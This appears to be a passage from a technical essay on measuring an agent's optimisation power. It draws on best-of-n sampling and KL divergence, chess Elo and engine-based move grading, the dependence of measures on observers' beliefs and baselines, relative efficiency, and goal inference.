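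Whether doubling the number of draws adds one bit depends on the order of the distributions in the KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives bounds for several kinds of divergence, including the divergence of the default from the best-of-n distribution, which is the order Garrabrant's measure uses. Without ties, this divergence equals $n-1-\ln n$ nats, which is about 10 bits for ten draws, 136 for a hundred and 1,431 for a thousand, so doubling the number of draws roughly doubles it.

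### Ties and better search methods

Researchers who compare ways of training language models have often treated $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer is better. Even an agent that gave the better answer every time would have a divergence of only 1 bit, so the true divergence cannot exceed 1 bit however many draws the agent makes, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

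The eight outcomes X0 to X7 show the same problem. Ten draws give a true divergence of 1.93 bits, close to the formula's 2.02. With a hundred draws the agent almost always finds X7, so the true divergence is 3 bits, but the formula gives 5.22.

The formula is accurate when the agent is unlikely to draw the same option twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no option has a default probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats. For a thousand draws, the error is negligible if every option has a default probability below one in a billion. This condition is plausible for long answers but not for yes-or-no answers.

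Beirami and colleagues also discuss a variant that builds an answer in blocks and keeps the best of several candidates for each block. They report that it generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth as many draws, which is another reason not to treat divergence as a count of computations.

### Estimating n from a choice

The commenter who in 2012 proposed describing an optimiser by its strength parameter also suggested another number: the $n$ for which best-of-n sampling best explains the agent's choice. If the choice is better than a share $u$ of the default options, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, which is largest when

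$$n=-\frac{1}{\ln u}$$

A choice that only just makes the best 1% gives $n\approx 99.5$, and one that only just makes the best 0.1% gives $n\approx 999.5$. For a single good choice, $n$ is almost the rarity measure without the logarithm.

One choice is weak evidence of $n$, however. An agent that makes five draws has about a 5% chance of reaching the best 1%, and an agent that makes 300 draws has about a 5% chance of missing it. More choices narrow the range, but the best-fitting $n$ can then differ greatly from what the average rarity suggests. If an agent makes nine choices that only just reach the best 0.1% and one that is average, its average rarity is 9.07 bits, about what we would expect from 300 draws. But the best-fitting $n$ is only 14, because an agent that makes hundreds of draws would almost never end up with an average option.

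In the example with eight outcomes, the best-fitting $n$ is infinite for the strong agent, about 3.2 for the erratic agent, 2.7 for the limited agent and 1 for the random agent. The estimate of 2.7 is the amount of random search that would best imitate the limited agent's choices. An agent's actual effort may be larger or smaller than this estimate. The limited agent, for example, examines six options.

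### Elo ratings

In chess, the most familiar measure of strength is the Elo rating, which depends only on the results of games. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. As *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, in the magazine Chance, explains, a player who is 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score.

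Elo predicts results only from the differences between players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating wouldn't change the predictions. Elo therefore has a unit, fixed by the odds of winning, but no absolute zero. It also doesn't show how far anyone is from perfect play. If every player in a closed group improved equally, their ratings would stay the same.

The reliability of the comparison depends on the opponents and the number of games. Stockfish's developers, whose chess program is one of the strongest, warn that ratings from different groups of opponents are difficult to compare. They typically need tens of thousands of games to measure small differences accurately. Their *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that placing Stockfish on the human scale has become virtually impossible, because humans can't win or draw enough games against it.

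One way around these problems is to grade the moves. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, points out that a game's result depends on luck and the opponent, and that professionals consider 50 games a year a lot. At 40 moves each, those games contain 2,000 decisions to grade.

### Grading moves when the game is solved

Computers have completely solved chess endgames with only a few pieces. For every position, a table lists the result of perfect play and how many moves it takes. Haworth (2003), in *Reference fallible endgame play*, used these tables to define a range of imaginary players. Suppose a player has several winning moves, and each leaves a win in some number of moves $d$. The reference player $R_c$ picks a move with probability proportional to

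$$d^{-c}$$

At $c=0$ the agent moves at random. As $c$ grows it approaches perfect play, and at very negative values it always chooses the worst move. At $c=20$, it is 6.7 times as likely to choose a win in 10 moves as a win in 11, but only 2.7 times as likely to choose a win in 20 as a win in 21. The agent is a noisy maximiser whose strength is $c$ and whose utility is minus the logarithm of the number of moves remaining.

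Haworth applied the model to two games between the grandmaster Walter Browne and Belle, Ken Thompson's chess computer. Browne had a king and queen against Belle's king and rook. From each starting position, perfect play needs 31 moves to win the rook or give mate. Belle used a table to defend perfectly and could claim a draw after 50 moves.

Browne failed to win the first game in time. After more preparation, he won the second on the 50th move. Perfect play would have taken 31 moves, and his inaccuracies added 19.

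Haworth estimated Browne's competence, $c$, by starting with equal probabilities for every whole number from 0 to 50 and updating them with Bayes' rule after each move. The average estimate ended near 20 in both games, although one was a draw and the other a win. This suggests that grading moves can give a more consistent estimate than grading results. The estimate isn't fully objective, though, because it depends on the starting range and probabilities, as Haworth notes. He also assumed that Browne would never choose a move that threw away the win.

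### Judging champions with a weaker program

No table covers a whole game of chess, so other researchers used a chess program instead. Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, compared fourteen world champions using more than 37,000 positions from title matches. A version of the program Crafty searched each position to a depth of 12 plies, or six moves by each side. A player's score was the average difference, in pawns, between Crafty's evaluation of the move it rated best and its evaluation of the move the player made.

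José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss. Vladimir Kramnik had the best performance in a single match, with a loss of 0.0903 pawns per move in 2000. In their 2006 match, Kramnik's loss was 0.1220 pawns per move and Veselin Topalov's was 0.1328.

Capablanca's positions were unusually simple, and all the champions made more mistakes in complicated ones. Guid and Bratko estimated how each champion would do in equally complex positions, and Kramnik came first. Difficulty remains a problem for this kind of measure. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, finds that positions with similar evaluations can require very different precision, and that most non-expert players struggle when many moves look reasonable.

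The choice of Crafty as referee caused a dispute, because its rating was only about 2620 and recent champions have been rated around 2800. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, pointed out that Crafty would come top of its own list with no mistakes, and that stronger programs would do worse because they would disagree with it more often. He gave the example of a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov against Nigel Short, which Crafty penalised by more than two pawns and didn't include among its twenty best moves.

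Bratko and Guid replied, in a letter published with Riis's article, that a weak referee can still rank players correctly. If a player finds the best move with probability $p$, the referee finds it with probability $p_c$, and there are $m$ equally tempting mistakes, they agree with probability

$$p'=p\,p_c+\frac{(1-p)(1-p_c)}{m}$$

In their example, three players find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The referee finds it 70% of the time, and there are ten possible mistakes. The referee agrees with the players 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of the time. These rates are far below the players' true accuracy, but they rank the players correctly. By their formula, the ranking is correct whenever the referee finds the best move more often than it would by picking one of the eleven moves at random.

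This answer assumes that the players and the referee make mistakes independently. Suppose a fourth player finds the best move in the same 70% of positions as the referee, and makes the same mistake as the referee in half of the others. The two agree in 85% of positions, so this player ranks above the one who finds the best move 90% of the time. Riis's example of Crafty judging itself is the extreme case, because the player and the referee share every mistake.

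In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko later tested whether shared mistakes distort the ranking of champions. They ran Crafty at depths from 2 to 12 plies and repeated the comparison with three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. Every program at every depth ranked Capablanca first, then a control group of other champions, then Max Euwe, then Wilhelm Steinitz.

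Rankings of closely matched players were less stable. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov at every depth, while Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov higher, and Bobby Fischer did much better with Rybka 3. The average losses also changed from one program to another. A program that makes mistakes can therefore separate players who are far apart, but Guid and Bratko's numbers can't be interpreted without the program and depth that produced them. The programs might still share some errors, so their agreement isn't conclusive.

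For human players, stronger programs have since made the problem less serious. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) also measures the distance between a player's move and a program's preferred move. It acknowledges that the program's move isn't always the best conceivable one, but argues that it is better on average than any human's. We still can't grade the strongest program of the day this way, because there is no stronger program to compare it with.

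### Fitting a model of mistakes to ratings

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth used the evaluations of all reasonable moves in a position, not just the preferred move and the one played. The other moves matter because missing a clearly outstanding move is a worse decision than picking among five nearly equal ones. The chess engine Rybka 3 searched to depth 13 and evaluated up to 50 moves per position. The analysis covered more than 6,000 games, each of which took six to eight hours on a processor core.

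If move $i$ is worse than the best move by $\delta_i$ pawns, their model gives it a weight of

$$y_i=e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}$$

The sensitivity $s$ determines how well a player notices small differences, with lower values meaning greater skill. The consistency $c$ determines how reliably the player avoids moves that they can see are worse. If $c$ were 1 and probabilities were simply proportional to these weights, the player would be a noisy maximiser of strength $1/s$. But Regan and Haworth found values of $c$ around one half, and another way of turning weights into probabilities gave better results:

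$$p_i=p_0^{1/y_i}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of the best move. They also shrank differences in evaluation when one side was ahead, because players then make larger errors.

They fitted the model to games between players with almost equal ratings. The table gives some of their results for 2006 to 2009, with losses measured in adjusted pawns.

| Elo rating | Program's first choice played | Average loss per move | Fitted sensitivity |
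|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 | 0.100 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 | 0.143 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 | 0.168 |

Move quality rises with rating across almost the whole scale, although players rated 1800 did slightly better than those rated 1900. The differences on single moves are small. In a position with two moves, one worse by half an adjusted pawn, the fitted model of a 2700 player chooses the better move 86% of the time, and the model of a 1600 player does so 75% of the time. Yet by the Elo formula, the 2700 player has odds of more than 500 to 1 in a game against the 1600 player. Over 40 moves, the difference in average loss adds up to about three adjusted pawns.

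The fitted values for a given rating hardly changed between the 1970s and 2009, so Regan and Haworth concluded that ratings had inflated little, if at all. Game results alone can't show this, because Elo has no fixed zero. However, they estimated their referee's strength at only 2650 to 2700, no stronger than the best players in their data. In later course notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702 Week 2+*, Regan uses the much stronger Stockfish 16. He reports that a straight line no longer best describes how agreement with the program rises with rating, a change he noticed as more games by players below 1600 became available.

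*Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) proposes updating ratings using both the loss on each move and the result of the game.

### Giving a chess program more time

Human players differ in knowledge and judgement as well as in how much they calculate. Weakening a chess program doesn't reproduce these differences. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared programs of various strengths with human players. A version of the program Leela rated 2700 on the paper's scale matched 40% of human moves whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. None of the versions tested played much more like humans of one level than those of another.

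To isolate the effect of computation, we need a program that plays against itself with different amounts of time. The Stockfish wiki page *Useful data* reports such a match. One copy had eight minutes for the game plus 4.8 seconds per move, and the other had an eighth of this. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a score of 77.8%. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 218 points, or an average of 73 for each doubling of time.

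In another match, both copies had the same time, but one ran on eight processor threads and the other on one. The copy with eight threads led by 179 points, with a margin of error of 14. So running eight threads for one minute gives weaker play than running one thread for eight minutes, probably because the threads duplicate some of each other's work. Even for a single program, the total amount of computation doesn't determine how well it plays.

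The Elo gain from doubling thinking time also depends on the program and how much time it already had. A contributor to the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* reported that the program Komodo gained 107 points when its time per move rose from half a second to one second, but 81 points when it rose from two seconds to four. A weaker program, Gaviota, still gained about 125 points per doubling.

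Part of this decline comes from how Elo treats draws. Another participant in that discussion noted that stronger programs draw more games, and that the gains shrink much less if we leave the draws out. In the Stockfish match with eight times the thinking time, counting only the 561 wins and 5 losses would give a lead of about 820 points instead of 218. Five losses are too few to make the 820 figure precise, but how we count draws clearly makes a large difference.

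Some of the decline must be real if chess has a ceiling. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Andreas Strangmüller ran 3,000-game matches in 2016 in which Komodo 9.3 played itself with doubled time. In the thread *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos discussed an extrapolation to a rating of 3700 to 3800, at which another doubling would gain nothing and every game would end in a draw. Blass claimed more recently, in the thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, that the best programs have almost reached this point, but gave no measurements. Someone in the same thread explained that a program changes its chosen move less and less often as it searches for longer, so extra time has fewer chances to improve the move.

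With continuous outcomes, an agent that samples at random gains another bit of rarity each time its computation doubles, however long it has searched. By contrast, doubling a chess program's computation gains it nothing once it draws every game against its slower copy.

### Reporting the result together with the computation

These cases support measuring the result and reporting the computation alongside it. As Armstrong argued, the result already reflects the extra search. Any conversion between time and strength would also differ between programs, as Komodo and Gaviota show, and would change as a program gets more time.

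Chess programmers already report strength this way. The rating site CCRL, for instance, has tested programs at both 4 and 40 minutes per 40 moves. A full curve of strength against time, which is Hanson's production function applied to chess, would also show whether one program leads at every time limit or only at some.

Neither case helps us find out what an agent wants. In best-of-n sampling, we decide how to rank the options before we estimate $n$. Suppose a choice is in the top 1% of the agent's ranking but exactly in the middle of an observer's. The agent's ranking gives an estimate of 99.5 draws, and the observer's gives 1.4. The observer would conclude that the agent had barely searched, although it had searched hard for something else.

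In chess, the rules determine who wins, but they don't fully determine what a player is trying to do on each move. Riis argued that in a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally good against a perfect opponent. Against a human, the best move is the one most likely to cause a mistake, which depends on the human. Haworth found that the best move can depend on the opponent even in solved endgames. In one position from Belle's games with Browne, two defensive moves were equally good according to the endgame table, but one was better against weak opponents and the other against strong ones.

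Grading moves by a program's evaluations can therefore make a different aim look like a lack of skill. A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament may choose a safe move over a stronger but riskier one, which raises their average loss even if they calculated both moves perfectly.

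## Whose beliefs the measurement should use when agents differ in priors or information

Two agents with the same goal and the same computing power can choose differently if their beliefs differ. Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and each agent opens one door in its own copy of the game. Agent A is 90% sure that the prize is on the left, so it opens the left door. Agent B is 60% sure that the prize is on the right, so it opens the right door. Each agent makes the best choice given its beliefs.

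To score the choices by expected utility, we need a probability that the prize is on the left, and the ranking depends on where that probability comes from.

| Beliefs used for scoring | A, which opens left | B, which opens right | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's beliefs | 0.9 | 0.1 | A |
| B's beliefs | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
| Even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |
| Actual result, if the prize is on the left | 1 | 0 | A |
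| Actual result, if the prize is on the right | 0 | 1 | B |

Each agent ranks first when measured by its own beliefs, as did the two agents whose priors led them to press different buttons. If we average the two sets of beliefs, the prize is on the left with probability 0.65, and A leads by 0.3. But A leads only because it is more confident, and it may have no good reason to be.

Beliefs also affect the baseline, so observers who agree on which door B opened and what it won can still score the win differently. Suppose the left door opens automatically if nobody chooses, the prize turns out to be on the right, and B wins it. By A's beliefs, the default had a 90% chance of winning, so B's win scores 0.15 bits of rarity. It scores 1.32 bits by B's beliefs and 1 bit by even odds. For someone who knew where the prize was, the default had no chance of winning, so the score is infinite.

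### Different evidence and different priors

Whether one set of beliefs is the right one to use depends on why A and B disagree. Suppose both started with even odds and then each saw a separate clue. A's clue is nine times as likely if the prize is on the left, and B's is one and a half times as likely if it is on the right. Together the clues favour the left by 6 to 1, so on the combined evidence A's choice of the left door scores 0.86 and B's choice of the right door scores 0.14. Neither agent reasoned badly, but A was better informed. B would accept these scores, because it would also have opened the left door if it had seen A's clue.

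If A and B have seen no clues and started with different priors, they have no evidence to pool. Only results can settle the disagreement, and a single result is weak evidence. A prize on the right favours B's beliefs over A's by 6 to 1, and a prize on the left favours A's by 2.25 to 1. But if they play 20 times and the prize is on the right 12 times, the results together favour B's beliefs by about 3 million to 1. When the game can't be repeated, the fairest report gives both agents' scores under both priors.

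Another approach is to ask whom an onlooker would follow. We can say that the onlooker endorses A's belief if, on learning that A gives the left door probability $p$, the onlooker adopts that number:

$$P(\text{left}\mid A\text{ gives left probability }p)=p$$

In the example with clues, B has a clue of its own, so it wouldn't adopt A's 90% exactly, but it would still copy A's choice of door. We might therefore rank two agents by whose choice an onlooker would copy after seeing both.

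Such rankings can be inconsistent. Suppose three agents each call heads or tails on a hidden coin. A careless agent peeks at the coin and calls the wrong side one time in four. A careful agent also peeks and is wrong one time in a hundred. A monitor calls heads if the careful agent was wrong and tails otherwise. An onlooker who hears the careless agent and the monitor follows the careless agent, because the monitor's call alone carries no information about the coin. An onlooker who hears the careless and careful agents follows the careful one. But an onlooker who hears the careful agent and the monitor should do the opposite of what the careful agent calls whenever the monitor calls heads. How useful an agent's choice is to someone else depends on what else that person knows.

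### Luck, knowledge and skill

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined that someone tells the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot would then have far more optimisation power than Einstein, though nobody would call him more intelligent. His advantage comes only from an action that he can think of and Einstein can't, not from status or strength.

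If one lottery ticket in ten million wins and there are ten million possible passwords, then he, a lottery winner, and a burglar who has found a flaw in the bank's security all achieve a result with a rarity of about 23 bits. We have to run the events again to see the difference between them.

| Person | Chance of success with fresh luck | Chance of success with a new password or winning number and no new tip |
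|---|---|---|
| Lottery winner | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Village idiot | certain | 1 in 10 million |
| Burglar | certain | certain |

The lottery winner was lucky, the idiot had knowledge, and the burglar had a skill, but the actual result can't distinguish between them. Judging the choice in hindsight doesn't help either, because anyone who now knows the winning number would say that the winner chose the best possible ticket. To exclude luck, we have to score a choice by its expected result, using evidence available before the draw.

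We can also exclude differences in knowledge by giving both agents the same information. If Einstein also learns the password, he can empty the account as easily as the idiot, and any remaining difference comes from what they do with the money. Someone guarding the bank shouldn't make this correction, because the idiot with the password is the one who can take the money. Hanson similarly asked Yudkowsky what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter answered that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, since a rich person can buy a phone that clever engineers designed.

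Whether an ability counts as knowledge or skill depends on how much we change between runs. A chess master who has memorised thousands of opening moves will play them well in every normal game, so this knowledge looks like skill. If we shuffle the back row before each game, the memorised moves become useless and look more like the idiot's password.

### The tidying robot

Even if two agents have the same beliefs, somebody has to supply the default distribution. Garrett Baker, commenting on mattmacdermott's post, objected that someone who knew everything would never find an optimiser. He also compared the rarity measure to defining atoms as whatever the hypothesis "an atom is happening" would predict. Such a definition might help us detect atoms, but he doubted anyone could build an atomic theory on it.

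mattmacdermott replied with the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose an observer thinks that, without the robot, the room has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy. The robot tidies it and scores 11 bits. The observer may know exactly how the robot works and be certain that it will succeed, but the score is still 11 bits, because the baseline concerns the room without the robot. If the observer becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy, and lowers the chance to one in a million, the score rises to 20 bits.

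So Baker was wrong that more knowledge always makes the optimisation disappear, since here it makes the score larger. With complete certainty the score would be infinite, which mattmacdermott avoids by ruling out probabilities of zero, as Bayesians usually do. But the score does depend on the observer, as Baker said. The same robot scores 11 bits or 20 for tidying the same room, depending on how sure the observer is about what the room would be like without a robot.

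A second commenter pressed the point, arguing that only one course of events happens. Someone who knew everything about the world would know that the robot tidies the room, and the alternative in which it doesn't exists only in people's minds. mattmacdermott thought that this would count against using counterfactuals to define anything. Anyone who dislikes counterfactuals can instead run a controlled experiment, recording what happens in a messy room with the robot, then setting up the room the same way and recording what happens without it.

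The experiment improves on an observer's belief by using a frequency that anyone can check, but establishing a high score takes many trials. If the room stays untidy in all 100 trials without the robot, the true chance of its becoming tidy could still plausibly be as high as 3%, so the experiment supports a score of only about 5 bits. Supporting 11 bits would take about 6,000 such trials.

The experimenters also have to decide what counts as setting up the room the same way. Suppose someone in the household tidies the room every Saturday. If the experimenters choose days at random, the room would get tidied without the robot one time in seven, and the robot scores 2.8 bits. If they work only on Saturdays, it scores zero. Repeating the experiment doesn't tell them which days to use.

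The choice of baseline matters less when we compare two robots. The difference between their expected utilities doesn't depend on the baseline, so observers with different baselines agree about which robot is better and by how much, provided they agree about what each robot achieves. If they measure by rarity instead, they never disagree about which of two results is better when both are certain, but they can disagree about the size of the gap.

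### Choosing a baseline

Another commenter on that post argued that every measure needs a baseline. Suppose we list one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a million in which they break in different ways, and rank the first outcome highest. If we simply count outcomes, a stone lying on the ground scores 20 bits because the laws of physics still hold. An objective baseline may exist in some cases, for example if all outcomes really are equally likely. Otherwise, the commenter said, people who try to avoid choosing a baseline still choose one but pretend it is objective.

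In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky describes how people choose a baseline without noticing. They compare a solution with what they could do effortlessly, so one that seems obvious doesn't impress them, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. If random search finds a solution one time in a million and half of all people see it at once, it scores about 20 bits against random search and 1 bit against a typical person. Yudkowsky thinks people said AI had made no progress partly because they compared programs with the village idiot and saw no intelligence in anything that did worse.

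A commenter under mattmacdermott's post compared the dispute with one in thermodynamics. It sounds wrong to say that ice cubes melt because we become less certain of their state, yet this seems to follow if entropy measures our uncertainty. Someone replied that Kolmogorov complexity could be used instead, since an ice cube takes a shorter program to describe than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anybody knows about it. They hoped to treat optimisation as a fall in a system's complexity, but were still working out the mathematics. This definition fits poorly when agents want complicated things, as when a composer fills a blank page with a symphony and makes the page harder to describe.

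### Finding the agent before measuring it

To set a baseline without the agent, we also need to know what to remove. Suppose a friend drives us to the airport through an unfamiliar city. We can't predict any of the turns, but we are 99% sure we will arrive on time. If there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route gets us there on time, a driver who turned at random would succeed one time in 59,049. Against that baseline, our friend's success scores 15.8 bits.

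But if we use our actual beliefs as the default, arriving on time scores about 0.01 bits. We consider every turn equally likely, but we expect to arrive whichever way the car goes because we believe our friend knows the way. To get the 15.8 bits, we have to ignore the driver's competence while keeping everything else we know about cars and roads. That is easy here, but only because we already know that the driver is the agent. We can therefore use the measure to check how powerful a known agent is, but we can't find agents with it alone.

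The problem doesn't arise when an agent takes us by surprise. A hiker who expects a wild forest at the top of a hill and finds a grid of houses already had a baseline without builders. For an agent we know well, such as a talented friend, we can form a baseline by replacing them with a typical person rather than removing them, but we still have to know which part of the world to replace.

We can also avoid default distributions altogether by measuring how an agent responds to small disturbances. Let $s$ be something that varies in the environment, $y$ the result we care about and $a$ the agent's actions. We compare how much $y$ changes when the actions stay fixed with how much it changes when the agent is free to respond:

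$$\log_2\left|\frac{(\partial y/\partial s)_{a\text{ fixed}}}{dy/ds}\right|$$

Suppose the temperature outside a house falls by one degree. With the heater's output held constant, the room cools by 0.8 degrees, but with a working thermostat it cools by only 0.05. The ratio is 16, so the thermostat scores log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Anyone who understands the house gets the same number, however certain they are of what the thermostat will do.

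This answers Baker's complaint but leaves other problems. We still have to decide which part of the house to freeze. The formula also measures how firmly the thermostat holds a temperature, not whether that temperature is good, so a thermostat that keeps the room at 5 degrees can score as high as one that keeps it at 20. And the formula doesn't apply to the two doors, because there is no small disturbance to respond to.

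### What one observed bit is worth

Suppose A and B have the same prior and the same method, but A can see one bit that B can't. Under some measures, that bit lets A achieve at most one extra bit of optimisation, but under others A can gain much more.

If agents A and B share one fixed goal and can only succeed or fail, observing a bit that is hidden from B can at most double A's chance of success. B can guess the bit at random and then do whatever A would do if it saw that value. B guesses correctly half the time, so it succeeds at least half as often as A. The chance does double when the bit reveals which of two doors hides a prize. Similarly, knowing a 50-bit password can multiply the chance of success by at most $2^{50}$. The extra bit can also at most double expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, although the absolute gain can still be large if the prize is large.

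The guess fails if we measure how much control an agent has over the outcome. To do this, we give the agent a random goal $G$, let it act, and see how much an outsider could learn about $G$ from the outcome $Y$. We measure this by the mutual information $I(G;Y)$, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about the other, and take the largest value that any policy can achieve. An agent that can steer the world into any of eight outcomes scores 3 bits, and an agent with no influence scores 0.

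In the simplest case, one bit of information gives an agent exactly one bit of control. For example, a lamp might light only when a switch matches a hidden setting that is equally likely to be up or down. An agent that can't see the setting has an even chance of getting the result it wants, whether it wants the lamp on or off and whatever it does, so it has zero bits of control. An agent that sees the setting can choose either result, so it has one bit of control.

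Suppose a machine accepts a 1,001-digit binary number. It prints the number if the last digit matches a hidden bit, and prints zero otherwise. An agent that sees the hidden bit can choose the other 1,000 digits freely, so it has about 1,000 bits of control. An agent that doesn't see it gets zero half the time, so it has only about 500. Observing one bit therefore adds about 500 bits of control, and this gain has no fixed limit because the number can be any length.

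The uninformed agent's existing control limits how much it can gain from learning the hidden bit. It can again guess the bit, and half the time it will then act exactly as the informed agent does. It therefore keeps at least half of the informed agent's control, minus at most one bit because the outsider may not be able to tell which guesses were right. Learning one evenly balanced bit can thus raise an agent's control to at most twice its previous value plus two bits.

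Each extra bit in the password doubles the ratio between the control of an agent that knows the password and that of an agent that doesn't. Suppose the machine prints a million-bit message only if the message comes with the right 50-bit password. An agent that knows the password has a million bits of control, while an agent that doesn't has about a billionth of a bit.

Crediting all of this to the password would be misleading. The agent also has to know that the machine exists and how to use it, and somebody had to build a machine that gives so much power to anyone with 50 particular bits. The credit also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. Whichever half of the password it learns first raises its control to only about 0.03 bits, and the other half then brings the remaining million. Real knowledge can work the same way. The choice of catalyst for making ammonia takes few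 bits to state but is worth a great deal to someone who already has a chemical plant.

### Judging a stronger agent from below

An observer is often weaker than the agent it is judging, and can't check the agent's beliefs or reproduce its reasoning. Yudkowsky's idea of relative efficiency is meant for this situation. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, calls an agent efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict.

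This applies to both beliefs and choices. An efficient agent may not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you can't predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. If you could, the agent could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate. Its strategy is also at least as good, by its own preferences, as any you can think of. The stock market is a familiar comparison, because prices are often wrong but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change in a large company's share price over the next month.

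Suppose someone predicts that a machine built to make paperclips will follow plan X, but you think of plan Y, which seems to make more paperclips. If the machine is efficient relative to you, Arbital recommends doubting the prediction first. If the machine does follow X, then either Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than you thought. You can't conclude that the machine will follow Y, because it may have found a plan better than both.

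Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* illustrates this with chess programs. A fairly strong amateur might beat a program from 1985, and could notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required. The same amateur could find no such habit in a program from 2015. If that program made a surprising move, the amateur should conclude that the move was better than it looked, or that the expected move was worse. The amateur can therefore explain the program's moves only by saying that they were likely to lead to a win.

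Efficiency depends on information as well as ability. If you watched someone put the prize behind the right door, you can predict that A is about to make a mistake, however clever A is. One kind of predictable error is also enough to make an agent inefficient. Arbital denies that companies are efficient, because a company's share price often jumps when the company finally dismisses a bad chief executive, which shows that outsiders had noticed the mistake. In the discussion below that entry, a critic objected that most arguments about superintelligence don't require a system to be at least as good as people in every way. They usually concern systems that are better than people in some ways and worse in others, and relative efficiency doesn't rank such systems against people.

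It also doesn't show how much stronger an efficient agent is. The time machine in the metaphor is an imaginary device that sees the future result of every possible output and produces the best one. It could find a 4,096-bit encryption key at once, which no realistic program could do. But to an amateur who played chess against both, the device and the 2015 program would always seem to have a reason for their moves. The amateur would have to let them play each other to rank them.

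An agent is sometimes said to have Vingean agency when an observer can predict a good result but not the moves that lead to it. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of predicting anyone smarter than oneself. Our friend who drives to the airport has Vingean agency from our point of view. We don't need to track the driver's beliefs separately from our own, because we expect the driver to be right wherever we disagree. When the car turns left, we conclude that the airport is probably that way.

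Vingean agency disappears once the observer knows as much as the agent. A passenger who learns the city as well as the driver can predict every turn, although the driver is no less competent than before. Vingean agency is therefore a poor general test of agency. Children clearly pursue goals, even though adults do most things better and can often predict what a child will do next. One reply is to judge agency from a more limited point of view. An adult who had to choose the force of every muscle in the child's arm would pick up a toy much less skilfully than the child does, so the child is the expert at that level of detail.

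Suppose the limited agent, which always reaches X5, watches the strong agent, which always reaches X7. If the limited agent considers the strong agent efficient relative to itself, it can predict a result worth at least 5. It can't predict whether the result will be X5, X6 or X7, but it may recognise X7 as better once it happens, since recognising a good outcome is often easier than finding one. It can then copy the choice, but this doesn't teach it the method, so it will need to watch again if the options change.

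The limited agent also needs a reason to believe that the strong agent is efficient. A single X7 isn't enough, because the random agent gets X7 one time in eight. The random agent would get three in a row only once in 512 attempts. Even a long record shows only that the strong agent does well on this type of problem, not how it would do on harder ones.

A surprising choice is evidence of superior knowledge only if the agents want the same thing. In the two-door example, suppose B believes that A knows exactly where the prize is. B is 90% sure that A wants the prize, but allows a 10% chance that A wants to avoid it. When A opens the left door, B should raise its probability that the prize is on the left from 40% to 86%, and its probability that A wants to avoid the prize from 10% to 14%.

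## Whether a weak agent can be said to share a strong agent's goal

The four agents share a goal only because we stipulated it. If we instead look for the goal that best fits each agent's choices, the weaker agents seem to have other goals. The table uses maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than a uniform guess does.

| Agent | MEG for the shared utility, in bits | Best-fitting goal | MEG for that goal, in bits |
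|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | the shared utility, or "reach X7" | 3 |
| Erratic | 0.60 | "reach X4 or X7" | 2 |
| Limited | 0.32 | "reach X5" | 3 |
| Random | 0 | none | 0 |

We can describe the weak agent as maximising the shared utility poorly or as maximising something else perfectly. The second description predicts its choices far better.

Subtracting the information needed to state the rival goal from its score only delays the problem, because we subtract it once while the score grows with every choice. Naming one outcome out of eight takes 3 bits, so after one choice "reach X5" has a net score of zero, and the shared utility, which needs no subtraction because we agreed on it beforehand, leads with 0.32. Each further choice adds 3 bits to the rival's score and 0.32 to the other, so the rival leads by 3 bits to 0.64 after two choices. For the erratic agent, there are 28 possible pairs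 of outcomes, so naming the right pair takes 4.8 bits, and the rival goal takes the lead at the fourth choice. In both cases, the rival's lead grows the longer we watch the agent.

We can construct such a rival for any behaviour. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* does this by giving a utility of 1 to whatever action the agent's policy would take after the history so far, and 0 to any other action.

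### An improvement that the agent misses

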